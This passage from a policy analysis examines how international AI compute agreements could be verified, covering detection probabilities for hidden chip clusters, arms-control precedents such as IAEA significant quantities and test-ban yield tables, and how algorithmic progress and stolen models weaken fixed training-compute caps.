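Now suppose that the methods always fail together, because whatever hides a site from one method also hides it from the other. The second method then catches no additional violations, so m is 0.3, and 60 of the 860 quiet states (about 7%) are cheating. The table gives the same calculation for other priors.

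| Probability of a violation before looking | After silence, if the methods are independent | After silence, if they fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 23.1% |

It is hard to establish whether the methods are independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent because a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of power. This is partly true, but both methods work less well on smaller sites, and a government trying to hide a site would presumably consider both. The true value of m is therefore probably between 0.09 and 0.3.

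Repeating a search has the same limitation. Inspectors may later find a site they missed by chance, but not one that their methods can never detect. If 30% of hidden sites are undetectable in this way, the probability of a violation in this example is still about 7% after ten years of finding nothing.

Failing to detect a small site is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose we initially put the probability of a hidden cluster of 100 H100-equivalents at 20%. If two independent methods each had a 10% chance of detecting such a cluster and both found nothing, the probability would fall only to 17%.

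Assuming no false alarms makes silence look slightly more informative than it is. If each method also had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging an honest state, silence would leave a 2.7% probability of a violation instead of 2.2%. False alarms matter much more when a method does flag a state. Any alarm would be proof if false alarms were impossible, but at the 10% rate, an alarm from at least one method would mean a 54% chance that the state was cheating. That is enough to justify asking questions, but hardly enough to impose sanctions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, and moving to more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns or partial penalties only if doubts remain.

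### The weakest check

A state can violate a compute agreement in several ways, and it needs only one of them to work. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing work is what its owner says it is, that this work follows the rules, that nobody is doing undeclared work on known chips, and that there are no large collections of hidden chips.

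Suppose that a state could commit a violation of a certain size in four ways, with detection probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and, for hiding chips, 40%. The average is 80%, but a state that knows these figures will hide chips and face a 40% chance of detection. This is why Baker and colleagues call the least reliable check the regime's "weak link" and treat its detection probability as approximately that of the whole regime. Raising one of the 95% figures to 99% would waste money. Adding another independent way to look for hidden chips would help, because two methods would then cover the route the state is most likely to take.

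Early nuclear safeguards had this weakness because they concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and they missed secret ones in Iraq and elsewhere, according to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*. Better accounting at the declared sites would not have solved the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of a compute agreement's verification to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. If the agreement also restricted research, the check on research might be the weakest. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), research needs relatively few chips, and its other inputs have no notable physical footprint.

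Baker and colleagues qualify their rule in two ways. A state may choose a riskier route for practical reasons, such as the expense of the safest one. It may also split a violation among several routes. Suppose a violation has a 40% chance of detection if the state uses a single route. If the state split it into halves that each had an independent 20% chance of detection, inspectors would have a 36% chance of finding at least one, which is slightly better for the state. If each half had a 30% chance, that figure would be 51%, and splitting would be a mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation that the regime as a whole must catch.

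A margin does not make measurements more precise. Many proposed checks depend on samples and approximations, and Baker and colleagues warn that such checks may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. At a declared site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a 1% uncertainty amounts to 11,000 H100-equivalents. A regime focused only on secret buildings could miss that much computing at a site its inspectors visited every week.

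Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful that six largely independent layers of verification could eventually support one another. Three would use chip features or devices attached to the chips, and the other three would use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But the technical layers still need substantial research, and until it is done, a state could probably circumvent them. An early agreement would therefore rely heavily on the non-technical layers, so it is important to know how well they have worked against a determined government.

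### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The worst precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The treaty took effect in 1975. At about the same time, the Soviet government was greatly expanding its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation it founded in the early 1970s. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

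The one conspicuous warning was an outbreak of anthrax in April 1979 that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally, so the outbreak could have been a false alarm. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

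For most of this period, a lack of proof meant very little because outsiders had no good way to get it. If they had a 10% chance of finding proof of a real violation by a given date, their failure to find any should have lowered a 20% suspicion only to 18%. Bayesian reasoning handles this case correctly, but people misapply it when they assume that a secret is likely to be detected because it is large.

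The Soviet case particularly weakens the argument that big projects leak. Suppose the programme had 10,000 employees who knew enough to expose it, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. If they acted independently, the chance that none would speak for 14 years would be less than one in a million. But they did not act independently, because they lived under the same government and had the same reasons to be afraid. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of these methods is unclear and depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The Soviet experience supports the more cautious view, at least for closed societies.

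A large data centre would probably be harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme was. The equipment for making biological weapons also makes vaccines, and a laboratory does not need 10 megawatts of electricity, as a large data centre does. A violation would also be easier to prove under a compute agreement with a duty to declare, because inspectors who found an undeclared cluster would not have to show what it was for. A Western spy who photographed a Soviet fermentation plant had not shown a treaty violation, because such plants were legal. The Soviet case is a better guide to small clusters than to large ones, and to any regime that depends mainly on informants.

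### Worst case and expected case

An experience like that can tempt people to assume that a rival is hiding as much as the evidence allows, especially when the harm could be irreversible. Such worst-case judgement has no natural stopping point, since somebody can always imagine a better-hidden site. On public evidence about AI chips, it would mean assuming a hidden site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or even a million if one trusted only the chip count.

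It can also lead people to treat a lack of evidence as grounds for an accusation. In early 2003 United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for several months without finding stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The American and British governments remained convinced that Iraq was hiding them, and invaded. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found only a few old chemical munitions, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The earlier suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But if inspectors are more likely to find something when a state is cheating than when it is honest, finding nothing must lower the probability that the state is cheating, even if only slightly, as with small clusters.

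Expected-case judgement weighs each possibility by its probability. If there is a 2% chance that a state has 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents and a 98% chance that it has none, the expected number is 2,000. This is useful for comparing regimes or deciding where to spend money on inspectors, but it is misleading as a description of the threat, because the state has either 100,000 or none. A government that prepared for 2,000 would be unprepared if the state had 100,000.

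A workable compromise is to plan for the largest violation whose probability exceeds some small threshold. Suppose that after a year with no detected violations, analysts put the chance of more than 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents at 15%, of more than 10,000 at 6%, and of more than 100,000 at 1%. A government willing to accept a 10% risk of a larger violation would plan for one between 1,000 and 10,000. A government that would accept only a 5% risk would have to plan for more than 10,000. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level an inspecting body might consider sufficient. Whether it is sufficient depends on the harm, and 90% would be a low standard for a violation that might kill millions of people.

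These estimates depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Governments would also start with different priors, so the same lack of detected violations would leave some of them much more suspicious than others. They might never agree about each other's intentions, but they could use experiments to agree on detection probabilities. Baker and colleagues recommend having experts try to defeat proposed checks before anyone relies on them. The parties could extend this to the search for hidden sites by jointly authorising a few test clusters of different sizes, keeping the locations from the inspectors, and recording how many the inspectors find.

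## Quantity: how much hidden compute is enough to matter

Inspectors might have a 95% chance of finding a site with 100,000 hidden chips and a 5% chance of finding one with 100. The parties cannot tell whether that is good enough until they decide how many chips would worry them. Nuclear inspectors settled on their equivalent thresholds for plutonium and uranium in the 1970s, and critics have argued for decades that those thresholds are too high.

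### The nuclear significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Less enriched uranium would need more processing before it could go into a bomb, so the figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235.

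A significant quantity is larger than a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for material that a bomb-maker would lose while making the weapon. Inspectors try to check each plant thoroughly enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during an accounting period.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has cited a 1967 United Nations document as the source of its plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures, according to *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), a paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. These figures are for a country's first bomb. In 1977, an advisory group of experts recommended detection goals to the IAEA as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards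 for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The provisional figures are still in use.

Cochran and Paine wanted the IAEA to cut its significant quantities to about an eighth of their size, or 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb reportedly contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, and the United States had tested weapons with much less by 1951. They also thought the threshold should be well below the amount needed for one bomb, because a government can take material from several plants. They objected to the allowance for losses because a bomb-maker could recover much of the lost material.

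The agency's head of safeguards replied that it had reviewed the figures repeatedly, taking account of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had never found enough reason to change them. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so someone who took less than 8 kg could still be caught. But the agency's spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that it had known for some time that the figures were too high. He said that its member states set them, and that lower figures could easily double the $68 million it spent on inspections each year. Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at Los Alamos, defended the existing figures, saying that experienced designers could manage with less material but it was not clear that terrorists could.

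The critics seem to have been right about the physics, and the spokesman more or less conceded it. The point about smaller diversions is fair, but it does not justify the figures, because they determine how often inspectors visit. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, halving the figure for plutonium would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the US Department of Energy already uses 4 kg. The IAEA's number is therefore a compromise between what a bomb needs and what governments will pay for, although the definition mentions only the bomb.

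A lower figure would also have forced some plants to change how they operate. Cochran and Paine describe a hypothetical fuel factory where 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment, and the operator can measure it only to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, just under one significant quantity. If the threshold were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and inspectors would have to ask the operator to shut the factory and clean it out.

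### One ton of chemical agent

The US Senate had a similar argument in the 1990s about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. In a 1996 speech in the Congressional Record, the speaker admitted that the treaty could not offer as much confidence as earlier agreements on missiles and bombers, which are easy to count. The speaker appealed to much the same standard as Nitze, and said it was impossible to meet the demand for high confidence made by Bob Dole, who had led the Senate's Republicans until that summer and was running for president.

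The dispute over whether the Chemical Weapons Convention could be verified depended on how much hidden production would matter. In 1997 the treaty's opponents proposed a condition that defined the production of one ton of chemical agent as militarily significant. American intelligence agencies had testified that small-scale production would be very difficult to detect, so a one-ton threshold made the treaty look unverifiable. A supporter replied that the agencies were confident of detecting cheating when it mattered most, which was when an adversary tried to turn illegal production into a useful battlefield capability. The Senate removed the condition and then approved the treaty 74 to 26 on 24 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

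The senators disagreed about the number because they had different dangers in mind, and both sides had a point. A ton of nerve agent might achieve little against an army with masks and protective suits, but in 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult had killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin. A government worried about terrorism would want a threshold in kilograms, while one planning for a large war might reasonably tolerate several tons.

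The amount of hidden compute that matters may also depend on how much a state already has, as Ford argued about nuclear arsenals. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises this problem for a proposed treaty on the material used in nuclear weapons. Many governments want the treaty's obligations to apply equally to everyone, but some parties would hold large stocks that nobody inspects.

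10,000 hidden chips would add only 1% to the computing power of a state with a million monitored ones. If the parties to a compute agreement mainly want to preserve a balance between rivals, they could set a higher threshold for that state than for one with far fewer chips. If they fear that any sufficiently advanced system could escape human control, a state's existing stock is irrelevant, and they should apply the same threshold to every state.

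### From chips to FLOP

By analogy with the IAEA's definition for nuclear material, a significant quantity of compute would be the approximate amount that might be enough to make a system the agreement is meant to prevent. In its inspection criteria, the IAEA assumes that a state may already have everything else it needs to turn diverted material into a bomb. The parties to a compute agreement would similarly have to assume that a violator has the necessary data, code and people.

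A hidden cluster's output follows from a simple formula:

FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that a run achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents rated at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 250,000 seconds, or about three days. A run of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times larger and takes about eight years.

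| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The columns correspond to the caps on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (10^24), the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues (10^25), and the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre (10^27). A site with 1,000 chips could break the lowest cap every month. The same site wouldn't matter under the highest cap, because its chips would wear out decades before they finished a run that exceeded it. A site with 100,000 chips could break any of the caps within a year.

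These times depend heavily on the assumed number format and utilisation. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on 8-bit numbers, which double the speed of an H100, and a utilisation of 50%. Each chip would then do two and a half times as much computation in a given time, so 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five, and 10,000 would reach 10^27 in about three. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so that an H100 gets the same rating in either format. But this adjustment affects only how many chips a state may hold, and a run in 8-bit numbers would still perform twice as many operations in the same time.

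A violator would be slower if it also needed compute for experiments. Developers usually try out many ideas before a large run, and a covert project that spent as much compute on experiments as on its final model would take twice as long. The parties would have to decide what counts towards a cap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the European Union's rules count all computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters of a deployed model, with specific exceptions.

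Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips needed to complete a run of a given size in a given time. To finish within a year, a violator would need about 79 H100-equivalents for 10^24 FLOP, 790 for 10^25, and 79,000 for 10^27. These are candidates for a significant quantity only if the danger begins at the cap, and Scher and colleagues deliberately set their cap below the point where danger begins. If the parties believed that the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, the figure would be 7,900 chips, whatever the cap was.

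### Where the analogy with plutonium fails

The amount of computation a hidden cluster can do depends on how long it runs, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for about one bomb however long a state keeps it. Ten thousand chips can perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a week and 2.5 × 10^26 in two years, so the number of chips alone doesn't establish the size of a violation. Inspectors who discovered such a site would also need to establish when it started work, perhaps from electricity bills or equipment delivery dates. An agreement therefore needs one threshold for the number of chips and another for the number of operations they perform.

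Chips are also reusable, unlike the plutonium in a bomb. A cluster that has finished one training run can begin another or run many copies of the model it just trained. Inspectors who recover stolen plutonium prevent it from being used in a bomb, but seizing chips would not undo a violation if somebody had already copied the trained model to another site.

The most awkward difference is that a given bomb design will not work below a certain amount of plutonium, but nobody knows of an amount of compute below which a dangerous model is impossible. Scher and colleagues write that the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and conclude that limits should be conservative. Any figure would also need regular revision since, by their estimate, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year.

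Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best available measure of a model's potential before its release, but say its correlation with capability has weakened, partly because developers now use more compute to let models reason while answering. They therefore recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This is sensible for a regulator who can see most of the market. It would work less well for a treaty, because a hidden model would be missing from the ranking, and because there might be no dangerous models, or 50 of them.

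So the parties would need an absolute number, and they would have to choose it without knowing how much hidden compute is dangerous. Caution alone is not enough to set the number, because someone sufficiently worried about new algorithms could argue that even 16 chips, or a gaming computer, might be dangerous. The IAEA's figures stay as high as they do largely because lower ones would be expensive, and cost would probably keep a compute threshold high too. It would be more honest for the parties to say this than to present the threshold as a technical finding.

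### Adding up small violations

A violator can evade a single threshold by committing many violations that each stay below it. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to that quantity over an accounting period. Inspectors look for protracted diversion by comparing a plant's whole account over time, because no single removal would stand out.

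Compute can add up over time in the same way. If a limit applied to each training run separately, a developer could stay under it by training the same model in stages. The EU's AI Act avoids this by counting the cumulative compute used to train a model, and the draft treaty's separate 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training serves a similar purpose.

The treaty's 16-chip rule protects well against one small unmonitored cluster training a large model from scratch, but very little against the same cluster modifying a model that someone else has trained. A cluster of 16 chips is too slow to threaten the main cap, but it could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, which requires approval, in 18 days, and could reach the post-training cap in six months.

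There is quite a strong case that the 16-chip limit is far too strict for a single isolated cluster. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP and did not cause a catastrophe, and 16 chips would need about 2,500 years to match one of them. The same reasoning could support a limit of 64 chips, or several hundred. But a limit of 64 would let a single cluster reach the main cap in 15 months, and it would let a violator assemble a given amount of hidden compute from a quarter as many sites.

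Hidden compute assembled from many sites is the harder problem. Ten thousand chips can be split into 625 clusters of 16, each legal if it works alone. The draft treaty forbids such clusters from working together on one training run, but inspectors who found one might have no proof that it was part of a larger group. The drafters expected ordinary internet connections to be too slow for this kind of training. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the treaty, later tested that expectation with a simulation and concluded that the treaty's definition of a cluster left a loophole.

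MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes limiting memory as well as speed. The new rule would cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the total for 16 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. The article estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a very large model across many sites, and require five times as many sites. Technicians would then have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and the article describes keeping such a project secret as highly unlikely.

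The amendment seems worth adopting, since it would place almost no burden on honest owners of small clusters. The numbers deserve more caution, because they come from a summary of a research report that MIRI had not yet published, and the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. Doubling the cost may not stop a government already willing to spend billions. The number of sites is probably the greater obstacle, though the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a closed state can keep many people quiet.

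The parties could also combine a limit on each site with a limit on the national total, which is closer to how the IAEA balances a plant's accounts. Each party would have to explain any gap above an agreed size between the chips it is known to have received and the chips inspectors can count, however widely the missing chips were scattered. Public data has a gap of about a million chips, which makes it useless for this, so the parties would need their own register.

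Random inspections could help estimate how much hidden compute a country has in total. Suppose that a country has 5,000 buildings that might hold a 1,000-chip cluster, and inspectors visit 500 of them at random and find three undeclared clusters, or 3,000 chips. Because they visited a tenth of the buildings, the best estimate for the whole country is 30 clusters, or 30,000 chips, although the true number of clusters could easily be 10 or 80. This method would work even if the clusters had no visible connection with one another.

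### When the significant amount is too small to detect

A verification regime is more reliable when inspectors can detect the smallest amount that matters. Nuclear safeguards do not always meet this condition. Plants that separate plutonium from used fuel cannot measure it exactly, and Cochran estimated that a government with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without the IAEA noticing. The agency did not raise its threshold in response. It also uses cameras, seals and surprise visits, which do not depend on measuring the plutonium, though Cochran and Paine doubted that these would catch a careful diversion by the people who run the plant.

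Whether hidden compute matters depends heavily on how much compute it takes to be dangerous. The figures below compare the number of chips needed to complete a run within a year with Koopmanschap and Barten's rough detection limit for an unconcealed site, 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| If the danger begins at | Chips needed for a one-year run | Compared with a visible site of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | About 130 times too small to find |
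| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | About 13 times too small |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | Slightly too small |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | Large enough, unless the state conceals it well |

Models trained with the methods of 2026 are unlikely to become dangerous at 10^24 FLOP, since developers have released many models trained with more compute. If the danger did begin there, searching for buildings would be almost useless, because a cluster large enough to see would finish its run in three days. A cap of 10^24 is useful mainly as a safety margin. A state that ran 100 hidden chips for a year would just exceed the cap and would still be a factor of 80 below 10^26. Verification can be effective even if it misses violations this insignificant.

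If some violations are large enough to matter but too small to detect, the parties could try to make smaller violations detectable or less useful. They could improve detection by tracking chips from the factory or rewarding informants. They could make small violations less useful by finding sites sooner. If inspectors could reliably find a site within three months instead of a year, a violator would need four times as many chips to finish in time, or about 32,000 for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A violation that large would be well above the smallest size that outsiders can detect, provided the state did not hide it. Restrictions on research would help keep the required number of chips from falling.

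In the chemical weapons debate, the treaty's supporters doubted that anyone could find a ton of chemical agent in a shed, but they expected to notice an army preparing to use it. Looking for later steps like this is less promising for AI, because a hidden project could use its model for research or cyberattacks without troops, exercises or a visible stockpile. Those uses might be no easier to detect than the training.

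The parties could publish both the amount of hidden compute they consider dangerous and the amount inspectors have found in tests, and admit it when the dangerous amount is smaller. It would be a mistake to close that gap by redefining the significant amount as whatever inspectors can find. Some governments would refuse to sign once the gap was admitted. Others might accept the risk, reasoning, as the chemical treaty's supporters did in 1997, that a small secret programme would be just as hard to find without a treaty, and would then be legal.

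## Capability: what hidden compute could produce

A threshold for hidden chips is only as good as the judgement of what those chips could produce. Arms control offers a careful example of such a judgement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions. American scientists have twice worked out what a state could learn from explosions too small to detect.

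### What a hidden nuclear test would teach

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, supporters of the treaty claim that any undetected tests would be too small to affect the strategic balance, while opponents believe that such tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. These are claims about capability, so weapons scientists can check them, at least partly.

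*Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), by a National Academy of Sciences panel, compared a world with some hidden testing to one where everyone keeps the treaty, to see how much of the treaty's benefit the cheating would destroy. It also compared the world with hidden testing to one with no treaty, to see whether an imperfect ban was still worth having. Because a hidden test matters only for what it adds, the report also asked what states could build without testing, which turned out to be quite a lot. Nobody had tested the type of bomb dropped on Hiroshima before it was used, and South Africa later made six lighter weapons of that type without a nuclear test.

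Ten years later, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) updated the panel's table of what a state could achieve at each yield. Yield is the energy of an explosion, expressed in tons of TNT. The table below simplifies the 2012 version. A boosted weapon uses a little fusion fuel to strengthen a fission explosion, and a thermonuclear weapon has a separate fusion stage.

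| Yield | Chance of hiding the test | What a state with little test experience could do | What an experienced state could also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Good | Practise weapons physics | Check that an accident would not set off a weapon, and validate some simple designs |
| 1 to 100 tons | Fair, depending on the place | Run safety tests and pursue simple designs | Develop weapons with yields well below a kiloton |
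| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Poor without evasion, better with it | Improve its designs and gain confidence in some small weapons | Prove compact weapons of up to a kiloton |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Very poor | Begin work on boosted weapons | Develop boosted weapons and fully test some small thermonuclear ones |
| Above 10 kilotons | None | Eventually develop full thermonuclear weapons | Develop new kinds of thermonuclear weapon |

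The nuclear tests that are easiest to hide are the least useful. The committee could not identify a significant advantage from tests below one ton, which are almost impossible to detect from a distance. Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy a really new type of strategic weapon, and the committee expected monitors to detect those even if the state muffled them in an underground cavity. Under Nitze's standard, the largest violation a state could hide (D) is about one kiloton, and the smallest that would harm the United States (M) is several kilotons.

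The committee also considered how large a test a government could expect to hide. Across much of Europe and Asia, the treaty's own seismic stations would have a 90% chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion in hard rock. To have a 90% chance of escaping detection, a government would have to stay at about 35 tons. It would usually need several tests to trust a new design, and even at that size its chance of hiding three would be only 73%. A cautious government would therefore attempt much less than it might be able to hide.

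A state's experience affects what it gains from a hidden nuclear test as much as the yield does. Russia and China would be the best at hiding a test, but they already have so many tested designs that the results would add little to the threat they pose. A newcomer would be more likely to be caught, and would mostly learn about crude weapons it could build without testing.

However, the committee judged harm rather narrowly, by whether hidden tests would force the United States to resume its own testing. It repeatedly concluded that they would not. But it accepted that a newcomer's crude weapons might pose a regional threat, and its conclusion about American testing would do little to reassure the newcomer's neighbours.

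### A similar table for hidden training runs

A table for AI has to rest on much weaker evidence, so the one below is only a sketch. It assumes that a hidden cluster runs for a year at 40% of its rated speed, and compares the total compute with that used for GPT-4 (around 2 × 10^25 FLOP) and for the largest training runs of 2025 (around 5 × 10^26 FLOP).

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Chance of hiding the site | What a state could do with public methods | What it could do with a stolen frontier model |
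|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Good | Train a model with 6% of GPT-4's compute | Adapt the model to a forbidden use |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Good | Train a model with 60% of GPT-4's compute | Adapt it repeatedly and run thousands of copies |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Poor without concealment, uncertain with it | Train a model with six times GPT-4's compute | Train it much further |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Poor | Train a model with two and a half times the compute of the largest 2025 runs | Train a successor |

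Having a stolen model plays the same role here as test experience does in the nuclear table, but it makes a far bigger difference, because a hundred chips are enough to modify a frontier model but almost useless for building one.

In one respect, the comparison with nuclear testing understates what a state gains by violating compute limits. A training run produces the AI system itself, whereas a nuclear test produces only information, and the state must still manufacture the weapon and fit it to a missile or an aircraft.

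The entries for AI would also need revising every year as algorithms improve, whereas no advance will make it possible to test a full thermonuclear weapon with a one-ton explosion.

### Changing who leads, or creating a danger

A violation has relative significance if it changes who leads in AI. It has absolute significance if it creates a dangerous system, whoever leads.

Suppose that a company has released a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which anybody can download. A state then secretly trains an equally capable model by running about 7,900 hidden chips for a year. It has broken the caps of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP by a wide margin, but it gains no advantage over anyone because it could already use the public model, much as a country gains little from secretly testing a crude bomb it could have built without testing. The copy also creates no new danger, since any danger it poses began when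 the public model was released.

This conclusion depends on what "public" means. Many models run only on their developers' computers, where the developers can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. A hidden model of equal ability would have no such restrictions. Its absolute significance might be considerable even if its relative significance were nil. The state would also have learned how to manage a large training run and would still have 7,900 chips for the next one, so inspectors who judged only the finished model would underestimate the violation.

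A state might also use hidden compute to take a six-month lead in models that do little harm, such as translation systems. Its rivals would have a commercial grievance, but people who want compute limits because they fear losing control of AI would have no particular reason to worry.

### How a fixed limit loses force

Between 2012 and 2023, the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to RAND, an American research organisation. That is roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year, the rate Scher and colleagues assumed.

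Recent estimates of the rate of progress are much higher for developers who are catching up, far above threefold a year, though these estimates are also less settled. A company at the frontier has to discover better methods, and most of its ideas fail, while a follower can copy the methods that worked and train its model on text written by better models. A covert project would usually be catching up, at least at first, so the higher rates may apply to it.

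The table shows how many hidden chips a violator would need for a one-year run to reach a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP on the day an agreement starts. The threefold rate comes from RAND, and the tenfold rate is an assumption that represents faster catch-up.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed at threefold progress | Hidden chips needed | FLOP needed at tenfold progress | Hidden chips needed |
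|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7,900 | 10^26 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2,600 | 10^25 | 790 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 880 | 10^24 | 79 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 290 | 10^23 | 8 |

At the start, the violator needs a site almost large enough for outsiders to notice. After three years at the threefold rate, the chips it needs would fit in three shipping containers. At the same rate, a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow the dangerous run after just over two years. After three years at the tenfold rate, the violator would need only eight chips, half the number that Scher and colleagues' treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring.

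To preserve the original margin, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year at the threefold rate, or by nine-tenths at the tenfold rate. After three years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10^22 or 10^21 FLOP, respectively. These cuts would eventually affect ordinary university research, so the parties could not continue them indefinitely.

The table may exaggerate the problem. RAND's estimate covers years when companies could run ever larger experiments, and an agreement that stopped those experiments would presumably slow the discovery of better methods. In addition, some methods save compute only in very large runs, so they would do little for a project with 290 chips.

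### Leaks, stolen models and computing at the time of use

A covert project could acquire algorithmic advances without waiting for them to spread. RAND warns that the theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could compress years of progress. At the threefold annual rate, a project that was three years behind and stole everything it had missed would need 27 times less compute, though its engineers would first have to learn to use what they had stolen.

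Stealing the model itself saves even more. A trained model is a computer file, and copying it takes a tiny fraction of the computation that went into training it. A violator could also use distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. This requires only enough access to ask the stronger model a great many questions, not a copy of its file.

The compute used to run a model loosens the connection further. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies on different parts of a problem. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Chips are less efficient at generating tokens than at training. If they achieve 10% of their rated speed, one H100-equivalent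 would produce 500 tokens a second, and 1,000 of them could run 10,000 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second.

The same 1,000 chips would need 80 years to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. If the state had stolen such a model, and it had no more than 100 billion parameters, the chips could run 10,000 copies at once. The number of hidden chips would still limit how many copies the state could run. But a cap on training runs would not apply to the work these copies did, and the amount of computation used would be a poor measure of how dangerous that work was.

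### The covert project in *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, includes an estimate of how far a large hidden project could get. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no deal.

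In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the new chip supply. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that both sides can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario. Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. Legal computing power grows enormously, while the governments try to slow how fast algorithms improve.

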